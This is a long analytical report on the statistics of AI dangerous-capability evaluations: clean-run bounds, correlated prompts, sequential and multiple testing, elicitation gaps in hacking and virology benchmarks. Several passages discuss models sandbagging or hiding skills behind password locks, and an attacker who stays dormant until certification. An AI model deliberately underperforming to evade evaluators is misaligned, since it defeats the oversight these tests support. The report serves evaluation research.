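The table applies both formulas to 520 prompts, and the lower rate is always half the higher one. Kaur gives the figures for 1, 0.1 and 0.01 percent in a different form. The 0.2 percent row follows from the same formulas.

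| Higher rate | Chance of a clean run at that rate | Likelihood ratio, clean run | Likelihood ratio, one harmful output | Clean prompts needed for a tenfold update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5% | 0.07 | 0.15 | 458 |
| 0.2% | 35% | 0.59 | 1.19 | 2,300 |
| 0.1% | 59% | 0.77 | 1.54 | 4,602 |
| 0.01% | 95% | 0.97 | 1.95 | 46,049 |

The last column gives the number of clean prompts needed to divide the odds of the higher rate by ten. That number is inversely proportional to the rate. AdvBench is big enough for a tenfold update at 1 percent and about ninety times too small at 0.01 percent. If nobody can run more than 100,000 independent trials, a clean run can't halve the odds when the rate is below about 0.0014 percent. Kaur concludes that if a harm is that rare, developers should stop asking for larger benchmarks and look for other kinds of evidence. Kaur doesn't claim that any particular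 chemical or biological danger is that rare, because nobody has good measurements of the rates.

Kaur also calculates the rate at which a clean run and a single harmful output are equally strong evidence. With 520 prompts, that rate is about 0.13 percent. A single harmful output is stronger evidence below that rate, and a clean run is stronger above it. Kaur emphasizes the second result because critics of benchmarks tend to assume that one failure always outweighs a clean run.

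The finding is less striking than it looks. At a higher rate of 1 percent, 520 prompts should produce about 5 harmful outputs, and at the lower rate of 0.5 percent they should produce 2 or 3. One harmful output is fewer than expected at either rate, so it favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 7. A clean run favours the lower rate by a factor of nearly 14, so both results are reassuring. Kaur states that one harmful output stops being evidence for the higher rate when that rate reaches about 0.27 percent. A clean run therefore outweighs a harmful output that points the other way only when the higher rate is between 0.13 and 0.27 percent.

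The comparison also doesn't apply to whether the model can ever produce the output. One reproducible success is nearly conclusive evidence that it can, no matter how many other trials fail.

### Choosing the rates

The likelihood ratio depends on two rates that the evaluator has to supply. Kaur mostly sets the lower rate at half the higher one because a 50 percent reduction is the improvement most often claimed in safety reports. For a dangerous capability, it is often more natural to set the lower rate at zero, meaning that the model can't do the task at all. If the higher rate is 1 percent, a tenfold update then takes 230 trials without a success, compared with 458 when the lower rate is 0.5 percent, and a single genuine success rules out the lower rate. If the lower rate is 0.9 percent, the same update takes about 2,280 trials. The number of trials therefore means little unless the evaluator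 also states the two rates being compared.

Evaluators also rarely know how often a capable model would succeed. Suppose they think there is a 50 percent chance that the model can't do a task at all, a 25 percent chance that it succeeds 1 time in 10, and a 25 percent chance that it succeeds 1 time in 10,000. They then run 520 trials and see no successes. This virtually rules out the 1 in 10 rate, but it is the likely result at the 1 in 10,000 rate. The probability that the model can do the task at all therefore falls only from 50 to 32 percent, while the expected success rate per attempt falls from 2.5 percent to about 0.003 percent, a factor of almost 800.

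A clean run can therefore be weak evidence that a capability is absent and strong evidence that it is unreliable. How much the risk estimate should fall depends on which of these matters for the harm in question. If each attempt requires months of work and expensive materials, a success rate of 1 in 10,000 is close to useless to an attacker, and the clean run should lower the estimate a lot. If attempts are quick, cheap and easy to automate, the remaining 32 percent deserves more attention.

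How low the odds have to go before release depends on the cost of being wrong. Kaur lets L stand for the cost of releasing an unsafe model divided by the cost of delaying a safe one. Release is the better choice when the odds that the model is unsafe are at most 1/L, so the clean run needs a likelihood ratio of at most

1 / (L × prior odds)

If releasing an unsafe model would be 100 times as bad as an unnecessary delay, and the prior odds are even, the likelihood ratio must be 0.01 or lower to justify release. Reaching that ratio takes 915 prompts with no successes when the higher rate is 1 percent, 9,204 when it is 0.1 percent, and 92,097 when it is 0.01 percent. Prior odds of 1 to 9 for the higher rate would reduce the number for 0.1 percent to 4,813.

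The threshold is useful because it makes evaluators state a tolerance for error before the test, but the rule treats a model with the lower rate as harmless. This is hard to accept when the lower rate is half the higher one, because a model that produces harmful outputs half as often would presumably cause about half the harm. The rule fits better when the two hypotheses are that the model has a dangerous capability and that it lacks it.

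### Correlated prompts and effective sample size

Benchmark authors often write a few templates and then many variations on each. If a model refuses one request for a toxin recipe, it will probably refuse the same request in slightly different words, so the second refusal adds less information than the first. The effective sample size is the number of independent trials that would carry as much information as the correlated ones. Survey statisticians estimate it by dividing the actual number by the design effect:

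design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the average number of prompts in a family, and ρ is the correlation between results in the same family, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). If families average 25 prompts and the correlation is only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4, so 520 prompts provide about as much information as 153 independent ones.

Putting 153 into the formula for the upper bound would raise it from 0.57 to about 1.9 percent. Kaur advises against this, because the design effect is an approximation for variances and the exact bound requires a whole number of independent trials. A beta-binomial model accounts for the correlation directly by letting each family have its own success rate. With the same correlation and family size, it gives a bound of about 1.2 percent. The crude correction therefore makes the bound too high in this case, but ignoring the correlation would understate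 it by about half.

When every trial fails, the data contain no information about how strongly results cluster. Evaluators have to estimate the correlation from another AI model that sometimes succeeded, or assume a cautious value. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026), in a report for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, recommend statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and separate the sources of variation in the scores. Evaluators could use these to estimate the correlation if the developer has run the same questions on several AI models.

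Anthropic's July 2023 documentation for Claude 2 shows how the choice of trial can matter. It reports that on 4 of 328 held-out prompts, the model gave a response judged more harmful than a fixed refusal. Kaur treats each prompt as a trial and calculates a 95 percent interval of 0.33 to 3.09 percent. But Anthropic sampled five responses to each prompt and did not report how many of the 1,640 individual responses were harmful. Users receive responses, so the rate per response matters more for deployment, but it can't be calculated from the published figures.

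According to the documentation, one of the 4 prompts disrupted the model in about half of its responses. If the correlation between responses to the same prompt were 0.5, the design effect would be 3, and the 1,640 responses would carry about as much information as 547 independent ones. Claude 2 is long out of date, but any developer who samples several answers to each question must also decide how to count them.

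The upper bound from a run with no failures also depends on what counts as one trial. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026), a protocol for AI evaluation, reports no false admissions among 20 physical components, which puts the upper bound on the false admission rate at 13.9 percent. Counting each combination of component and operating regime separately gives 54 cases from the same test, again with no false admissions, and lowers the bound to 5.4 percent. The protocol bases its safety claim on the 20 components and reports the 54 cases only as description. That is the right choice if one component tends to behave similarly across regimes.

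### Why an adaptive campaign is one trial

In expert red teaming, individual messages aren't even approximately independent trials. An expert who sends 100 messages, choosing each based on the previous reply, has made one long attempt. Kaur counts the whole campaign as a single trial and thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse the framework by counting the messages separately. A second trial would have to start over with a different expert or a different random seed, with nothing carried over.

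One such trial can still provide as much evidence as thousands of fixed prompts. Suppose a campaign would succeed against 90 percent of dangerous models and 10 percent of acceptable ones. If it fails, the likelihood ratio is 0.1/0.9, or one-ninth. If each fixed prompt had a 0.1 percent chance of success against a dangerous model and a 0.05 percent chance against an acceptable one, it would take about 4,400 prompts without a success to shift the odds as much. But if the campaign would also succeed against 85 percent of acceptable models, a failure has a likelihood ratio of only two-thirds, and even five such failures are weaker evidence than one failure of the first kind of campaign. These percentages are Kaur's illustrations, not measurements.

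Evaluators need to know a campaign's specificity as well as its sensitivity, so a high attack success rate alone does not make the campaign informative. They can estimate sensitivity with a positive control, a model known to have the capability, but the estimate will be too high if the model under test is sandbagging. Specificity is harder to estimate because it requires a model that everyone agrees is acceptable.

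*Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026) describes a sound alternative to counting a campaign as one trial, in which the auditor in effect bets on each next result. If the hypothesis under test is true, no betting strategy has a positive expected gain, so the chance of ever multiplying the initial stake by 20 is at most 5 percent. This limit holds even if the auditor chooses each case based on the earlier ones and stops whenever they like. In the paper's experiments, the method sometimes reached a firm conclusion after as few as 20 observations.

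The steps inside a campaign can therefore provide usable statistical evidence if the auditor sets up the analysis in advance. The betting method replaces the formula for independent trials, which still can't be applied to 100 dependent messages. The paper's guarantee of robustness also requires a sufficiently powerful auditor, so Kaur's question of how often the search would find a failure that existed still applies.

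### What developers have reported

Kaur reviewed nine public documents about models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta to see whether a reader could do these calculations. Only one result across the nine documents included exact counts of both harmful outcomes and trials. None reported how strongly the results were correlated.

Kaur calls the audit preliminary, and its documents date from 2023 to May 2025, so it can't show how developers reported their results in 2026. A developer that has run an evaluation could easily report the missing numbers, because it already knows how many prompts it used, how many answers it sampled for each, and how many were harmful. Without those figures, an outside reader who sees "no harmful outputs observed" can't tell whether the upper bound is 0.1 percent or 14 percent.

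Even complete figures apply only to the conditions of the test, so a bound from AdvBench holds only for requests like those in AdvBench. Kaur found that the prompts in two public benchmarks resemble each other about three times as closely as they resemble a sample of 9,089 real user queries. Those queries came mostly from ordinary users. Attackers' requests might be much more like the benchmark prompts, but Kaur knew of no large public collection of such requests.

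The success rate can also change after the test. Singh considers an attacker who has access to the information an AI agent receives, does nothing during the assessment, and acts once the evaluator has certified the system. The evaluator sees exactly what an unattacked system would produce, so no statistical test can tell the two apart. In simulations where AI models directed robots, this strategy led to commands that brought the robots too close together in 34 of 36 episodes after certification. More trials before certification would tighten the bound on the system's behaviour during the assessment, but only continued monitoring or restrictions on access could limit what happens afterwards.

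### Deciding when to stop

*Target-Oriented Statistical Compression* (Bukkapatnam and Karuturi, 2026) treats the claim that a capability is absent as a one-sided hypothesis test. The evaluator picks a threshold success rate, assumes that the model's true rate is at least that high, and tests whether it succeeded too rarely to fit that assumption. If none of the n trials succeeds, the p-value, which is the highest probability of such a result under the assumption, is (1 − threshold)^n. This is another form of the upper-bound calculation. With a threshold of 1 percent, 299 trials without a success give a p-value just under 0.05. With the same threshold, 50 trials without a success give 0.61, so an evaluation of that size could never support the claim.

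Evaluators who want to stop early once the answer is clear can't check the ordinary p-value after every trial and stop when it looks low enough, because each check is another chance to be wrong. The sequential probability ratio test, which Abraham Wald developed in the 1940s, solves this problem by setting stopping boundaries in advance. After each trial, the evaluator updates the likelihood ratio between two chosen success rates and stops when it crosses either boundary.

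Suppose the evaluator wants to distinguish a success rate of 1 percent from a rate of 0.1 percent, with a 5 percent chance of error in each direction. If there are no successes, the test ends in favour of the lower rate after 326 trials. A single success adds about 254 trials to the number needed to reach that conclusion. Two successes in the first 150 trials end the test in favour of the higher rate.

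A conventional test with the same error limits would need 628 trials and allow up to two successes. If the true rate is 0.1 percent, the sequential test needs about 390 trials on average, nearly 40 percent fewer. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi likewise report average savings of up to 40 percent when the capability is absent. Running fewer trials saves time and money but doesn't make each trial more informative. Evaluators could use the savings to improve elicitation, which the formulas don't account for.

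### Testing many capabilities

Suppose a developer tests a model for ten dangerous capabilities, and the model has all ten at the threshold rate. If each test has an independent 5 percent chance of wrongly ruling out its capability, the chance of at least one such error is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40 percent. *Recipes for Calibration Checks in Safety-Critical Applications* (2026) gives the same figure for ten simultaneous checks and notes that positive correlation between them lowers it somewhat.

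The Bonferroni correction divides the permitted error by the number of tests, so each of ten tests has to meet a 0.5 percent standard. For runs with no successes, Colombi and colleagues give the corrected rule of three as ln(M/α)/n, where M is the number of categories, α is the total error allowed and n is the number of trials in each category. With ten capabilities and 520 trials of each, the upper bound rises from 0.57 percent to about 1.02 percent. With a hundred capabilities it rises only to about 1.46 percent, because the logarithm grows slowly. They warn against correcting only for the categories that had no successes. A developer who tests ten capabilities and sees no successes on four still has to correct for ten.

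Bonferroni's error guarantee holds however the tests depend on one another, but *Multiple testing* (2026) explains that the correction is overcautious when they are strongly and positively correlated. Capability tests plausibly are, since a model that is good at one kind of hacking is often good at another. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi also offer a correction based on the Simes test, which puts the p-values in order and compares the smallest with α/M, the next with 2α/M, and so on. It can detect patterns that Bonferroni misses, but its error guarantee can fail under some kinds of dependence. According to *On the false discovery rate of one-sided p-values under Gaussian dependence* (2026), for one-sided tests on bell-curve data with no positive correlations, the true error rate is at most 5.147 percent when the nominal rate is 5 percent.

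A developer needs no correction if it makes a single claim, that all ten capabilities are below 1 percent, and makes it only when all ten tests support it. If the claim is false, at least one capability is at 1 percent or more, and the test of that capability would wrongly clear the model at most 5 percent of the time. The developer would therefore make the false claim at most 5 percent of the time. Correction matters when the developer makes a separate claim about each capability, and it matters most when the developer highlights the clean runs and says little about the rest.

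## Experiments on how often tests miss a capability the model has

A run of 520 failures puts an upper bound on a model's success rate with the prompts, tools and time that the evaluators gave it. The same model may have a very different success rate with a better setup. Of the available evidence, experiments that compare setups come closest to measuring a test's sensitivity.

Measuring a test's sensitivity requires models known to have the capability being tested. Researchers can create such a model by hiding a skill in it, or discover later that a model that scored poorly could have done much better.

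### Hiding a skill behind a password

In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained language models to show a skill only when the prompt contained a password. Without the password, each model imitated a much weaker one. The researchers then tried to bring the skill back without the password. They knew how well each model performed with the password, so they could tell how much of the skill an elicitation method had failed to recover. The skills included writing code, solving maths problems, answering multiple-choice questions and explaining what was wrong with code.

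Fine-tuning on a single good demonstration was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks that called for a long answer. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each example carries less information. Fine-tuning on one group of problems usually recovered performance on other groups too, even ones locked behind a different password.

Poor demonstrations worked less well, however many there were. When the demonstrations came from a weaker model, performance often stayed far below the level reached with the password. Greenblatt and colleagues note that this weakens one of Anthropic's evaluations of Claude 3, which relied on demonstrations from an earlier version of Claude.

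They also tried reinforcement learning, which needs no demonstrations, only a way to recognise and reward correct answers. It recovered most of the skill at writing and criticising code. It did worse on maths when the locked model was imitating one that was very bad at maths, because the locked model seldom produced a correct answer to reward.

These results are shares of performance recovered, so calculating a test's sensitivity from them requires a threshold for a positive result. Suppose a locked model solves 80 percent of problems with the password, and the threshold is 50 percent. A method that gets the model to 70 percent without the password gives a correct positive, while one that gets it to 45 percent gives a false negative, even though it recovered more than half of the performance.

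A password-locked model is more useful for exposing bad elicitation methods than for confirming good ones. A method that can't find a skill the researchers planted would probably miss natural ones as well. But a method that finds the planted skill may still miss others, because the training may have hidden that skill in a way that is easy to undo. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models that had the lock from the start of training. Unlocking these still worked but took two to four times as much data. The lock also imitates only skills that some prompt could bring out, so it can't show how much a model would gain from new tools or from training that teaches it something new. The results are also weak evidence about prompting as an elicitation method, since the researchers made no special effort to make the locks resist clever prompts. A model that deliberately underperformed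 might be harder to unlock than any of these.

### Hacking tests that missed what the models could do

*CyberSecEval 2* (Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues, April 2024) introduced a set of security tests from Meta. In some of them, a model had to exploit flaws in short programs. It received the source code and had to reply with one string of input, without writing out any reasoning. The models did badly, and Meta's researchers concluded that the models "aren't likely to disrupt cyber exploitation attack and defense" in their current state.

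Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, ran the same tests with a system called Naptime. It let the models reason at length, browse the code, run Python scripts and use a debugger, for up to 16 steps per attempt. On the buffer overflow tests, where the model has to overrun the memory a program has set aside, GPT-4 Turbo had scored 0.05 in Meta's paper. With Naptime, it scored 0.71 in one attempt, which is the increase Barnett and Thiergart cite, and 1.00 in ten.

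Barnett and Thiergart describe these scores as percentages of flaws exploited, but the benchmark gives partial credit. When Glazunov and Brand repeated the original prompt, every solution was a partial one, so GPT-4 Turbo had not fully exploited a single flaw. Their buffer overflow scores for four models were:

| Model | Original prompt, 1 attempt | Original prompt, 20 attempts | Naptime, 1 attempt | Naptime, 20 attempts |
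|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.21 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.26 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.99 |

Gemini 1.5 Flash's low score was mostly due to poor prompting. Neither the original prompt nor Naptime's stated that the model needed to exploit a vulnerability. Adding one sentence to state this raised its score with 20 attempts from 0.26 to as much as 0.72.

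Suppose a score of 0.5 counts as a positive result. At least three of the four models could reach it, but the original prompt gave a negative result for all of them, even with 20 attempts. Its observed sensitivity was therefore zero out of three. With only three models, the formula for a run with no successes allows a true sensitivity of up to 63 percent. Still, the original negative results were almost no evidence that these models couldn't do the tasks.

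On a harder group of tests, in which the model had to crash a program, the gains were smaller than the rise in top score from 0.24 to 0.76 that Google's team reported. The model had 20 attempts for the 0.76 score, and some of the programs had an unintended shortcut. With the shortcut removed, GPT-4 Turbo's score rose from 0.12 to 0.32 with one attempt and to 0.55 with 20.

Glazunov and Brand thought substantial progress was still needed before such tools would matter in a security researcher's daily work, and they didn't conclude that the models were dangerous. Better elicitation overturned Meta's finding about what the models could do on the tests, but Meta's conclusion about their practical effect largely held.

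*Hacking CTFs with Plain Agents* (Turtayev, Petrov and colleagues, 2024) found a similar gap on InterCode-CTF, a set of high-school-level hacking puzzles in which the solver must find a hidden piece of text called a flag. Google DeepMind had reported that Gemini 1.0 solved 24 of 81 puzzles, and took this as a sign of low hacking ability. Palisade Research's agents solved 81 of 85.

That comparison mixes different models, which exaggerates the effect of elicitation, so it is fairer to look at GPT-4o alone. With the benchmark's basic setup, GPT-4o solved 26 of 85 puzzles in one attempt and 43 in ten attempts. With Palisade's setup, it solved 79 in five attempts. Palisade had installed more software, let the model see its full history, allowed 30 turns instead of 10, and prompted it to plan and to reason before each action. These are ordinary techniques, and no single one explains the gain.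 When the best version of the agent was limited to 10 turns again, it solved only 4 fewer puzzles. The basic setup had also ranked the models misleadingly, with the older GPT-4 solving 40 puzzles in one attempt and GPT-4o solving 26.

Some of the later success may have come from memory. When the researchers told an agent to submit flags without solving the puzzles, it got 9 right. Subtracting all 9 from GPT-4o's later score and none from its earlier one would still leave the later score at 70. However, this test can't rule out subtler kinds of memorisation.

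### Larger computing budgets in 2026

Current models have had much more training in reasoning and tool use than GPT-4o, so clever prompting may matter less than it did in 2024. But evaluators can still stop them too early. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tracks the length of the hacking tasks that a model can complete 80 percent of the time, measured by how long a skilled human would need. It had estimated that this length was doubling every 4.7 months, with a limit of 2.5 million tokens (the chunks of text a model reads and writes) per task.

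AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens increased the estimate for the best models from roughly 2 hours to 14 and made the trend for models released over the past year about 60 percent steeper. Newer models gained more from the extra tokens than older ones, so a fixed limit understates capability more with each generation. The 14-hour figure is less certain than the rise itself. AISI had earlier given the longest task in the suite as 12 hours, so the estimate probably extrapolates beyond any task the models attempted.

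A low token limit can make a positive result impossible. No model completed AISI's simulated network attack, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, with fewer than 30 million tokens. A limit of 2.5 million tokens would have given a negative result for every model, including those that could complete the attack with more tokens.

Attackers could easily afford the larger token budget. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with the security company Irregular, reports that a run at the 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average. About 8 percent of AISI's tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. The samples were too small to estimate individual success rates precisely, but a negative result at the lower limit deserves little weight if a $10 run could reverse it.

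More computing doesn't help on every task. On HealthBench, a set of medical tasks, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running an exploit. If so, the gap may be smaller for advice on laboratory work, where the model can't see whether the cells grew. But *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) cautions that a score can also level off because of a limit on time or turns, so evaluators need to rule these out before they treat a flat curve as the model's limit.

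The before-and-after cases show that tests can miss a great deal, but they can't show how often. Teams may be less likely to publish a two-point gain from a month of work on better prompts than a fourteenfold increase in a benchmark score. Results from people who tried hard and gained little are therefore especially valuable.

### OpenAI's attempt to find the worst case

Before OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss in August 2025, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues tried to make it as dangerous as a sophisticated attacker could (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). They assumed the attacker had technical expertise, specialised data and millions of dollars' worth of computing, but could not build a comparable model from scratch.

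The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it almost never refused. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and gave it specialist questions, along with protocols that contained deliberate errors. For hacking, they gave it a command line and a browser and trained it on 264 practice challenges.

The biology scores rose substantially on several tests. On one set of questions about biological threats, the safety-trained model scored zero because it refused to answer, while the fine-tuned version beat the expert score of about 20 percent. On finding errors in laboratory protocols, even the fine-tuned version scored below experts.

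Hacking scores barely changed: the gain on professional-level challenges was within the margin of error, and the model completed none of the simulated network attacks without hints. Other methods, such as generating several possible next steps and picking the best, added no more than four percentage points. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75 percent of the professional-level challenges. Someone searching public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but an attacker on a live system would probably be detected.

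On OpenAI's tests, the fine-tuned model scored below OpenAI's o3 on everything except one biology test, where it was a point ahead. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" threshold. *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that OpenAI's safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss didn't reach "High" either, even with this fine-tuning. The comparison with o3 supports that conclusion only if OpenAI judged o3 correctly. If its tests had underestimated o3, they could have underestimated gpt-oss in the same way.

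Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that they may not have brought out the model's full capability. Their training sets were small, their tools were basic, and they didn't put back the hazardous biology that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. Many of the hacking failures came from poor time management, trouble with tools and giving up too soon. Palisade had got large gains on easier puzzles by changing the tools and the turn limits, so better software around gpt-oss might have improved the results more than extra training did. The study is good evidence about what a well-funded and capable attacker could have done with gpt-oss in August 2025, but weaker evidence about what people will do with the same weights later, which matters because OpenAI can't take them back.

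A record of everything evaluators tried would help outsiders judge such studies. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* describes a checklist under which researchers set a baseline, run a pilot, keep test answers out of the training data, look for egregious failures and try every prompting technique that might help. AISI's researchers also report what didn't work. A negative result is stronger evidence that a model lacks a capability if ten serious attempts to raise its score have failed than if nobody tried. AISI is also trying to define a minimum budget for an informative test by checking whether the hardest task a model can complete has stopped getting harder as the budget grows.

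### Whether a test can set an upper bound

Barnett and Thiergart object to upper bounds on a model's capabilities because evaluators have no principled way to tell whether they have elicited its best performance. They add that a model that narrowly fails every component of a dangerous task might learn what it lacks from the material it reads while working.

*Safety Cases*, by Joshua Clymer and three co-authors, accepts much of this. It says red teams will probably overlook some strategies and fail to find the best software to put around a model. It therefore proposes a margin of safety, where the developer shows that the model fails even at much easier versions of the dangerous task. The paper's example is GPT-2, an early language model. Nobody can prove that no future technique would make GPT-2 dangerous, but it is so far from having the necessary skills that the possibility hardly affects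 a risk estimate.

*Safety Cases* is right about GPT-2, and Barnett and Thiergart's claim is too strong if it means that failures are never good evidence of a limit. But only weak models fall short by a large margin. *Safety Cases* gives this kind of argument its lowest rating for scalability, because a system able to do half of all cognitive work would probably have some of the dangerous capabilities.

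How much of the disagreement remains depends on who would use the capability. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* distinguishes between using elicitation to estimate what a human misuser could get from a model and using it to bound how the model itself will behave. For the first purpose, evaluators need to be at least as good as the attackers at getting results from the model. A red team of 100 full-time contractors plausibly has more labour and skill than all the likely lone terrorists combined. Barnett and Thiergart concede that for misuse, evaluators need to consider only what humans can elicit. But a model acting on its own might use abilities that no evaluator elicited, and a larger red team doesn't rule this out.

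A useful upper bound is therefore possible in principle for misuse of a model that stays on the developer's servers. The 2024 cases are a reason to check that the evaluators are better than the attackers. Palisade needed only weeks and well-known techniques to beat published results from much larger organisations. With open weights, the evaluators would have to stand in for everyone who later works on the model, which Redwood Research thinks a developer probably can't do.

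### How large the margin would have to be

A low benchmark score doesn't provide a safety margin. GPT-4 Turbo's score on the buffer overflow tests went from 0.05 to 1.00, so a rule that treated any score below 0.1 as safe would have failed. A margin measured in task difficulty is more informative, and AISI's time estimates give a rough scale of difficulty for hacking tasks.

Suppose a model becomes dangerous when it can reliably complete attacks that take an expert 40 hours. That threshold is invented, but the token budgets and task lengths that follow are AISI's. With 2.5 million tokens, the best models can complete attacks that take an expert about 2 hours, which looks like a twentyfold margin. With 50 million tokens, they can complete attacks that take about 14 hours, and the margin is less than threefold. Evaluators who use the smaller budget would need a sevenfold margin just to allow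 for what the models could do with the larger one.

They also need to allow for later improvements in how people use a model. Suppose, again with an invented figure, that each year better tools and prompts double the length of task a given model can complete. If the developer keeps the model on its own servers and retests it every six months, the margin has to cover a factor of only about 1.4, so a 14-hour result would be acceptable. If the developer releases the weights and people use them for three years, the margin has to cover a factor of 8, so the model would have to stay below 5 hours with the large budget, or about 43 minutes with the small one.

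AISI cites research in which elicitation techniques improved performance as much as using 5 to 20 times more training compute would have. Evaluators who had used only simple prompts would therefore want the model's training compute to be at most one-twentieth of the level at which they expect danger to begin. Those who had already applied the best techniques would need a smaller margin.

Either way, evaluators have to measure the distance properly. GPT-3.5 Turbo hardly improved when it got Naptime's tools, but Glazunov and Brand expected that the sentence missing from the prompt would have helped it, as it helped Gemini 1.5 Flash. The small improvement may therefore be weaker evidence than it seems that weak models stay weak.

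## Benchmark scores, task scores and pass-fail thresholds

Even when evaluators have elicited a model's best performance, someone has to decide what its score implies. The answer changes as models improve, because a score that was once exceptional eventually becomes ordinary.

### The Virology Capabilities Test

The question set that Zhang describes is the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which has 322 questions about laboratory work on viruses. SecureBio, an organisation that works to prevent pandemics, created it. According to SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance*, 68 virologists, who averaged nearly six years of research experience, submitted more than 500 problems from their own laboratory work. Each problem describes an experiment, often with an image, and asks what went wrong or what to do next. Other experts reviewed the questions, and SecureBio removed those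 that non-experts could answer with a web search. It also left out a small amount of material it judged too hazardous.

In the multiple-choice version, the model gets four to ten statements and has to select every correct one and no others. There is no partial credit, so blind guessing works at most about 1 time in 15.

To get a human baseline, SecureBio gave virologists only questions from their declared specialties, and they averaged 22.1 percent. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8 percent on the whole test and outscored 94 percent of the virologists on the questions they had answered. The first model to beat the median expert was Gemini 1.5 Pro, released in February 2024.

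Scores have kept rising since. In April 2026 SecureBio measured 52.0 percent for a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54 percent for OpenAI's next flagship model. Open-weight models are in the same range. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) covers the 107 text-only questions in a revised version of the VCT, on which experts scored 21.1 percent. GLM-5.2 scored 56.4 percent and Reflection AI's model, Beam, scored 52 percent. These figures aren't directly comparable with scores on the full test, which includes images.

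Each answer in the key is the consensus of a few virologists. SecureBio thinks the experts scored low because individuals are worse than expected at identifying that consensus, while models have absorbed it from many scattered sources. SecureBio also found a few cases where models consistently disagreed with the answer key, so some of the gap between 54 and 100 percent may come from mistakes in it.

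### How a benchmark loses its value

When models scored below virologists, a low score helped to rule out the ability to guide a novice through producing a virus. Nearly all models now score above virologists, so a high score is weaker evidence of that ability, just as a positive malaria test is weaker evidence that malaria is causing an illness where many healthy people carry the parasite.

Suppose a model tests positive if it beats the median expert, and 95 percent of models that could guide a novice do. If only 5 percent of models that couldn't guide a novice also beat the expert, a positive result multiplies by 19 the odds that the model could guide a novice. If half of them do, it multiplies the odds by 1.9, and if 90 percent do, by only 1.06. A negative result divides the odds by 19 in the first case but only by 2 in the last, because few models of either kind score below the expert.

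Current models seem close to the last case. Reflection AI ran 13 open-weight models on another SecureBio test, about laboratory work with the human pathogens of greatest concern. The lowest score was 48.3 percent, above the expert reference score of 31 percent. One of the models was OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, which the company had judged to be below its "High" level for biology even after trying to make it as dangerous as possible. If OpenAI was right, a model can beat the experts on such questions without having the capability that matters.

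A benchmark is saturated when scores are so close to the maximum that it can no longer separate good models from better ones. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that most publicly described multiple-choice tests of biological risk had saturated, with the VCT as an exception. Scores on the VCT are about 54 percent, so it can still rank models. But when models are compared with experts, all those that beat every expert get the same top percentile. GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol both did, so only their raw scores separate them.

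### Why answering questions isn't laboratory help

When a model answers a VCT question, a virologist has already noticed which details matter, taken the right photograph and, in the multiple-choice version, listed the right answer among the options. A novice with a failed experiment has to notice and describe the important details alone, and then carry out the model's advice.

One objection is that asking such questions already takes expertise. SecureBio replies that tutorials, manuals and AI models can bring a beginner to the point where they need experienced guidance, and that the VCT covers the problems found at that point. This reply addresses knowledge well but leaves out manual skill, equipment and materials. SecureBio also asked some of the virologists whether a model this good would help them, and almost all expected large productivity gains. This is evidence that the advice is useful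 to people who can already do the work.

A model that answers questions well may still do poorly on computer tasks. Beam tied for third among the 13 models on the VCT and came first on the human pathogen test, but it came eleventh on both tasks that required an agent to design DNA fragments. On the harder one, Kimi K3 averaged 46.2 percent and Beam 27.9 percent, although Kimi K3 had scored slightly lower on the VCT. The design-task rankings are rough because each task used only ten sequences. GLM-5.2, however, led both the VCT and one of the design tasks. Question scores give some information about performance on these tasks, but less than their precision suggests. Laboratory trials with novices come closer to measuring the capability in question.

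### Counting steps in a simulated attack

On a long task, evaluators can record whether the model finished or how far it got. The Last Ones, the UK AI Security Institute's 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, allows both. The model has to map the network, steal credentials, move between machines and take sensitive data from a protected database. According to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, the 32 steps fall into 9 milestones, which track the model's progress.

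AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Claude Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and never finished. Claude Mythos Preview averaged 22 steps and finished in 3 of 10 attempts, the first model to finish. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing*, a later version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts. GPT-5.5 finished in 3 of 10, one more than in the figures Anterola and colleagues use.

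If AISI had reported only whether each model finished, Opus 4.6 would have had the same result as GPT-4o, an early model in the same comparison. Readers would have seen a series of failures and then a sudden success. A simple calculation shows why completion can appear so abruptly. Suppose the attack consists of 32 equally hard steps in sequence, and a run ends at the first failure.

| Chance of clearing each step | Average steps completed | Chance of finishing | Chance that none of 10 runs finishes |
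|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 8.7 | 3% | 71% |
| 95% | 15.3 | 19% | 12% |
| 98% | 23.3 | 52% | 0.1% |

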